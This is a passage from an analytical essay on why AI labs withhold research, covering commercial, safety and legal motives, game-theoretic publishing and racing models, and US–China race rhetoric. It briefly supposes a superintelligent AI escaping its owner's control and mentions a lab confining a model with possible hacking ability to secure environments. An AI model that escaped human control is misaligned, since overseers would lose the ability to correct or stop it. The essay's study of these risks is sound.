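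### Lawsuits, embarrassment and slow reviewers

Some secrecy has nothing to do with belief, commerce or safety. The most important other reason is the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data, which critics suspected was behind the omissions in the GPT-4 report.

Developers of open-weight models provide the clearest sign that labs have a separate reason for hiding data. DeepSeek, for instance, released the weights of its R1 model and explained the training method, but disclosed much less about the data. A company that publishes both is not trying very hard to keep rivals behind. It may still say little about its data because it fears lawsuits or because the data is valuable for training later models.

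Companies also withhold results that would embarrass them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares selective publication by technology companies with the tobacco industry's research, which was much more favorable to its products than independent research was. A company can create a favorable impression without inventing anything, by publishing the benefits and leaving out the harms, or by describing only the safety measures that worked. DeepMind's reported withholding of papers in which Google's models did worse than others fits this pattern. The growing number of safety reports carries the same risk, since readers cannot tell which tests a lab ran and left out.

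Slow peer review is a weaker explanation, because it affects where a lab publishes more than what it reveals. OpenAI posted the GPT-4 report without waiting for peer review and still left out the number of parameters.

### When one decision serves every motive

Many decisions would have been the same if a lab had held only one of the three motives. Suppose a lab would gain $10 million by publishing a training method. Keeping the method secret would protect $15 million in sales, and the lab's leaders value the better chance of a decisive lead at $40 million and the reduction in accident risk at $12 million. Each of these benefits exceeds $10 million, so any one motive would be enough for the lab to withhold the method.

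Now suppose that publishing would bring in $50 million. The three motives for withholding are worth $67 million together, so the lab still withholds. Without the hoped-for lead, they would be worth only $27 million, and the lab would publish. Without the sales they would be worth $52 million, and without the safety benefit $55 million, so the lab would withhold in either case. Only removing the belief in a lead changes the decision. Both examples look the same to an outsider, because no paper appears in either, and the lab's leaders may not know what they would have done without one of the motives.

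The motives also lead to one another. OpenAI's founders turned to investors because they thought AGI would need billions of dollars, and the investors then expected a return. Anthropic thought it had to build leading models to do useful safety research, which meant finding customers to pay for them. A lab may even keep its best model in-house simply to save money on research. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

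The most informative cases are those in which the motives conflict, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude, its sharing of Mythos Preview with competitors, and SSI's refusal to sell anything. In each case the lab gave something up, so its choice is better evidence of its motives than a refusal to publish that also protects its sales.

### A judgement on each episode

The grades below are based on all four tests. High confidence means several tests agree and none clearly contradicts them. Low confidence means at least two explanations fit about equally well.

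Anthropic's secrecy about capabilities research is the hardest to grade. Its policy began before it had much to sell, which suggests a safety motive, but its forecast to investors and later reports of competitive reasons suggest belief and commerce. The main reason the GPT-4 report withheld details is much clearer, because Sutskever publicly ranked competition, the less flattering reason, above safety. The grade for SSI is only moderate because the company has never said it expects the first developer of superintelligence to keep a lasting lead.

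| Episode | Main explanation | Role of winner-take-all belief | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan to share less later, 2016 | Safety, given a possible hard takeoff | Small; the founders feared a single winner but did not give this as a reason for secrecy | High |
| GPT-2's delayed release, 2019 | Safety | Little or none | High |
| Secrecy about scaling results, 2019–20 | Competition, commercial or for a decisive lead | Possibly large | Low |
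| GPT-3 through an API only, 2020 | Commerce, with safety second | Small | Moderate |
| First Claude kept in-house, 2022 | Safety | Small; Anthropic feared a race | Moderate |
| Anthropic's private capabilities research, since 2023 | Safety and commerce together | Moderate | Low |
| Google's product-first rule, 2023, and DeepMind's embargo, 2025 | Commerce | Small | High |
| Details left out of the GPT-4 report, 2023 | Commerce, with legal risk for the data | Small to moderate | High |
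| o1's hidden reasoning, 2024 | Commerce, with some safety | Unclear | Moderate |
| SSI's silence, since 2024 | Pursuit of a single very large prize | Large | Moderate |
| Meta's withheld weights, 2026 | Commerce | Small | Moderate |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Safety, at some commercial cost | Little | Moderate |
| Redactions in METR's report on Anthropic, 2026 | Protection from rivals, for commercial or safety reasons | Unclear | Low |

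## Whether belief in a decisive lead can fulfil itself

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, and the depositors conclude the rumour was true. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true.

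The belief in a decisive lead would fulfil itself only if it started or intensified a race and made the competitors more secretive, and if that secrecy then gave one of them a lead that the others could not close. If the secrecy produced no such lead, the competitors would bear the harms of racing for an advantage that was never available.

OpenAI's first days show how quickly belief in a decisive lead can intensify competition. Its founders set up a rival to Google because they feared Google would win alone. On launch day in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay. The founding team's salaries went up by $100,000 the next day, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

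### A publishing game between two labs

Suppose two equal labs each decide whether to publish their methods, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one lab's payoff, and the other lab faces the same choice.

| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes | 4 | 0 |
| Lab withholds | 3 | 2 |

Two rival labs each do best when both publish, because each builds on the other's work. A lab that withholds while its rival publishes can still read the rival's papers, but it loses recruits and outside help. Suppose publishing is worth 4 to a lab if its rival also publishes and 0 if not, while withholding is worth 3 if the rival publishes and 2 if not. If q is the probability that the rival publishes, publishing brings 4q on average and withholding brings 3q + 2(1 − q), so publishing is better only if q is above two thirds.

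The outcome therefore depends only on what the labs expect of each other. Two labs get 4 each if they trust each other, and 2 each if they expect secrecy. As with Merton's bank, the fear has no basis until people act on it.

Now suppose both labs come to believe that the winner will take everything, and that being the only one to withhold is worth 5. Each lab then does better by withholding, whether its rival publishes (5 against 4) or withholds (2 against 0), so both withhold and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because the gain each lab expects would lead it to withhold even if it were certain that the other would publish.

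A weaker belief in a decisive lead can also discourage publishing. If withholding while the rival publishes is worth w, and w is below 4, a lab does better by publishing only when the probability q that its rival publishes exceeds 2/(6 − w). At w = 3.5, the lab must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will publish, even though publishing is still the best response to a rival that does.

One lab's belief in a decisive lead can be enough to make both labs secretive. If the first lab thinks withholding alone is worth 5, it will always withhold. The second lab may think withholding alone is worth only 3, but if its rival withholds, it would get 2 by withholding too and 0 by publishing. It will withhold if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is a believer. The belief may also survive when it is wrong, because once both labs withhold, neither finds out what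 withholding alone would have brought.

Real labs make this choice many times, so each could publish for as long as the other does. With a payoff of 5, a lab that breaks this arrangement gains 1 point once and loses 2 in every later round. It can expect no net gain from doing so if the chance of another round is at least one in three. A lab that thinks the race is almost over has less reason to keep the arrangement going, even if it does not expect a larger prize. The arrangement also requires each lab to notice when the other starts withholding, which is difficult because outsiders can't see an unpublished paper.

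Demis Hassabis's complaint about "freeloaders" who read but do not contribute resembles the version of the game with a payoff of 3, in which falling trust is enough to end openness. DeepSeek fits the game less well. It published its R1 training method even though OpenAI had kept its own method private. DeepSeek had recruits and users to gain and a smaller lead to lose, so its payoffs were different. The game better describes labs that are roughly level at the frontier.

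### Why knowing more about rivals can add danger

Competitors in a race can also skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A large μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks.

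In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e enmity, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A belief that the winner will dominate would raise e, because it gives a team more to fear from losing.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when e is 1 and zero when e is 0.5. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, which differ only in e, the teams' attitude to losing.

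The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose a level of safety that suits an average position. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more care, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and try to overtake. When e is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the leader builds its AI with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

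When μ and e are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, though complete ignorance is safer still.

The result is easy to misapply to publishing, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but not how to copy them. Labs in 2026 mostly withhold their methods while public test scores rank their released models, which puts them close to the most dangerous row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the top row was nearer the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work.

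They also noted that secrecy can hinder trust, and that teams able to make agreements could escape the race to the bottom. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published to support limits on capability might therefore reduce danger if an agreement follows and increase it if none does.

In Gan's model of competing labs, the danger also depends on the size of the prize. When Gan set the winner's prize at 0.25 and left the importance of timing unchanged, the risk in the race fell to 48.7 percent. At 0.75, the labs raced as hard as the model allowed. Gan found that outsiders can infer only the product of the prize and the value of a head start from how hard labs race, so they can't tell whether the labs expect a larger prize or a more decisive lead.

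*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave. Participants raced against each other in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

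The researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Most clearly, the 338 participants tended to copy their opponents. The odds of a participant choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Being behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

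These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need replication. The participants were not running companies, and the experiment did not vary what they believed about the prize. Still, the findings make it plausible that one competitor's haste spreads to another even if neither is especially reckless.

### Talking about a race with China

Beliefs about a race also spread through speeches, lobbying and government plans. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced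 that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is more sceptical about the race between the United States and China. It argues, in terms Amadori and colleagues quote at length, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race narrative. Many of those who do promote it stand to gain from investment and looser regulation. The paper holds that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

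Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably require.

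The article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. A government could also hide a project or start one later. Still, when a country has no visible project, there is only weak support for the claim that it is racing.

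Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous partly because it could fulfil itself. Others have made the same point, including a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) and Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Showing how this happens is harder, but one route is through domestic politics. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American government's AI Action Plan made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance.

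Government policy is a second way the belief could fulfil itself. According to the article, belief in a decisive strategic advantage helped shape American limits on chip exports to China. David Sacks, who later advised the White House on AI, argued that letting Chinese systems run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. If he was right, export limits meant to win the race could make China a more independent competitor.

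Zeng (2025) found that American success in AI had become a main source of anxiety among Chinese strategists and had sped up China's plans. The strategists wanted to catch up with the United States more than to overtake it. This supports the idea that one side's efforts stimulate the other's, but they were worried by American achievements, which would have existed without any speeches. On a panel carried by the Sinica Podcast, one speaker was asked whether "rivalry" was the right word and answered "yes, because both sides believe it is," which implies that it no longer matters who believed it first.

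Race rhetoric can also affect what labs disclose even if their leaders do not believe it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI companies cite competition with China to argue against regulation. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." The argument does not always succeed, since California later passed the law that requires labs to publish safety frameworks.

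### A trap or a lack of trust?

If a race is a prisoner's dilemma, changing what the competitors expect of one another will not stop it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, like the publishing game with a payoff of 3. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask whether a state that believes this should race.

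They give three reasons why winning might be worth little. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A technology able to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Finally, the few people in charge of the technology would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which could end democracy at home.

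In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

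Much depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. Someone who thinks the winner could keep control of its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy might value that outcome at 12, which would make racing better whatever the rival does. Critics can accept every step of Katzke and Futerman's game theory and reject only that number.

In another of their examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on its estimate of what China will do. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. If it put China's chance at 5 percent, it would hold back. China would be making a similar estimate about the United States, and an American project would raise that estimate.

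Inspections could break this cycle, but they have to prove that a state is keeping its promise without exposing secrets whose loss would weaken it. Labs face the same difficulty when they let evaluators in and then redact what the evaluators find. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about states because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones. They concede that better algorithms could change this. That concession is more important now that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with far less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

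### The case that the race is real anyway

People who favour racing reply that the advantage is real whether or not anyone talks about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If they are right, calmer language would not remove the incentive to race, and a country that stopped talking about a race might lose it.

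Some critics of the race accept that it has started. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that race thinking makes precautions and dialogue less likely, but added that an AI race had in practice long been under way. The historian Niall Ferguson, cited in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026), sees two races, one among a few companies and another between the United States and China.

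Commercial rivalry can keep AI companies racing even without belief in a decisive lead. ChatGPT threatened Google's business, and Google would have had to respond even if nobody there had heard of a decisive strategic advantage. Beliefs about how much the winner would gain probably still affect how much investors will pay to stay in the race.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes racing from having an incentive to race. She agrees that companies and countries are racing and say so, and compares her position to pointing at champions playing chess and denying that it is a chess tournament. But she argues that going fast is not clearly good for them, even in selfish terms. Depositors in a bank run also really do rush to withdraw their money, so the existence of a race does not prove that the winner will get what the racers expect.

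### Whether secrecy can create the lead

A secretive lab gains a lasting lead only if it pulls ahead faster than its rivals catch up. Suppose its lead is L months. Each month of lead gives it better private tools, which let it gain a further a months on its rivals every month. Meanwhile the rivals close a fraction d of the gap each month, by learning from the leader or making the same discoveries. Then

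dL/dt = (a − d)L.

If a, the monthly rate at which a lead grows, is 0.08 and d, the monthly rate at which it erodes, is 0.10, a three-month lead shrinks to 1.9 months in two years. If secrecy lowers d to 0.05, the lead instead grows to 6.2 months. Nobody has measured a or d, but evidence about both has improved.

Labs have the best opportunity to raise *a* when they keep a strong model for internal use, because it can speed up their research while rivals must use weaker ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was spending more than $600 a day on them at the prices customers pay. By October, that figure was $2,400.

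OpenAI reported in November that the agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In the September figures, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning.

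Agents can do a lot of work without speeding up research by the same amount. If they did 46 percent of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so research could go at most 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI made a similar point about bottlenecks and noted that researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

A lab also gains on its competitors only to the extent that its private model is better than the best one they can use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have strong models of their own, and smaller developers can rent one. OpenAI's figures do not measure the difference between a lab's private model and the best one available to its competitors.

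Restricting a strong model inside a lab may not slow the lab down much. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. The computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but work that researchers moved to other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures cover only one week and one kind of training, and the replacement work may have been less valuable.

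OpenAI said it published these measurements to inform the public and encourage other labs to disclose theirs. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at about the same time. But evidence that automated research works also gives competitors a reason to hurry.

Secrecy has less influence over d, because it doesn't block every way rivals can catch up. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, and a quarter of the people Zeki Data counted leaving DeepMind in a year went to Anthropic. Rivals can also find the same method independently, as DeepSeek apparently did within months of OpenAI's o1. Secrecy works best against distillation, since a rival can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use. A lab therefore protects its lead more by no longer selling its best model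 than by delaying a paper.

Publicly visible leads have been short. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, and the gap had not steadily grown or shrunk since 2024. In the equation, that would mean a and d were roughly equal. This gap is weak evidence about unreleased models, where any secret lead would be.

Customers do not seem to lock in a lead either. Lawfare published an argument in May 2026 that AI products have few network effects, so a product does not become much more useful as more people use it. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there, but a company can switch to a better language model. This weakens the forecast of one lasting market winner more than it weakens the fear of a hard takeoff, in which AI capabilities would rise too quickly for customers to matter.

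### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

Secrecy can also help a rival by revealing that there is something to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to their discovery. He found none, and noticed that well-known American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

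The Soviet government resumed its research on uranium that autumn, partly because of Flerov's letter and partly because Soviet spies had been reporting on British plans for a bomb since 1941. Flerov's inference was correct, and he needed only a library to make it. He could tell which subject mattered from the same silence that had kept Fermi's graphite measurements from the Germans.

Inferring a secret project from a rival's silence works only when silence is unusual. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and that such a project would produce a year of silence 90 percent of the time. If silence would otherwise occur only 5 percent of the time, observing it raises the estimate to 67 percent. If silence would otherwise occur half the time, the estimate rises to just 17 percent.

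AI labs now withhold so much that outsiders can learn little from one missing paper. When DeepMind began to hold back selected work on generative AI, a sudden gap in an active line of research could still have been informative. A lab that is silent about everything, as Safe Superintelligence is, gives no such clue. A rival that already believes a lead can be decisive may then find it safer to assume the lab is ahead and speed up its own work.
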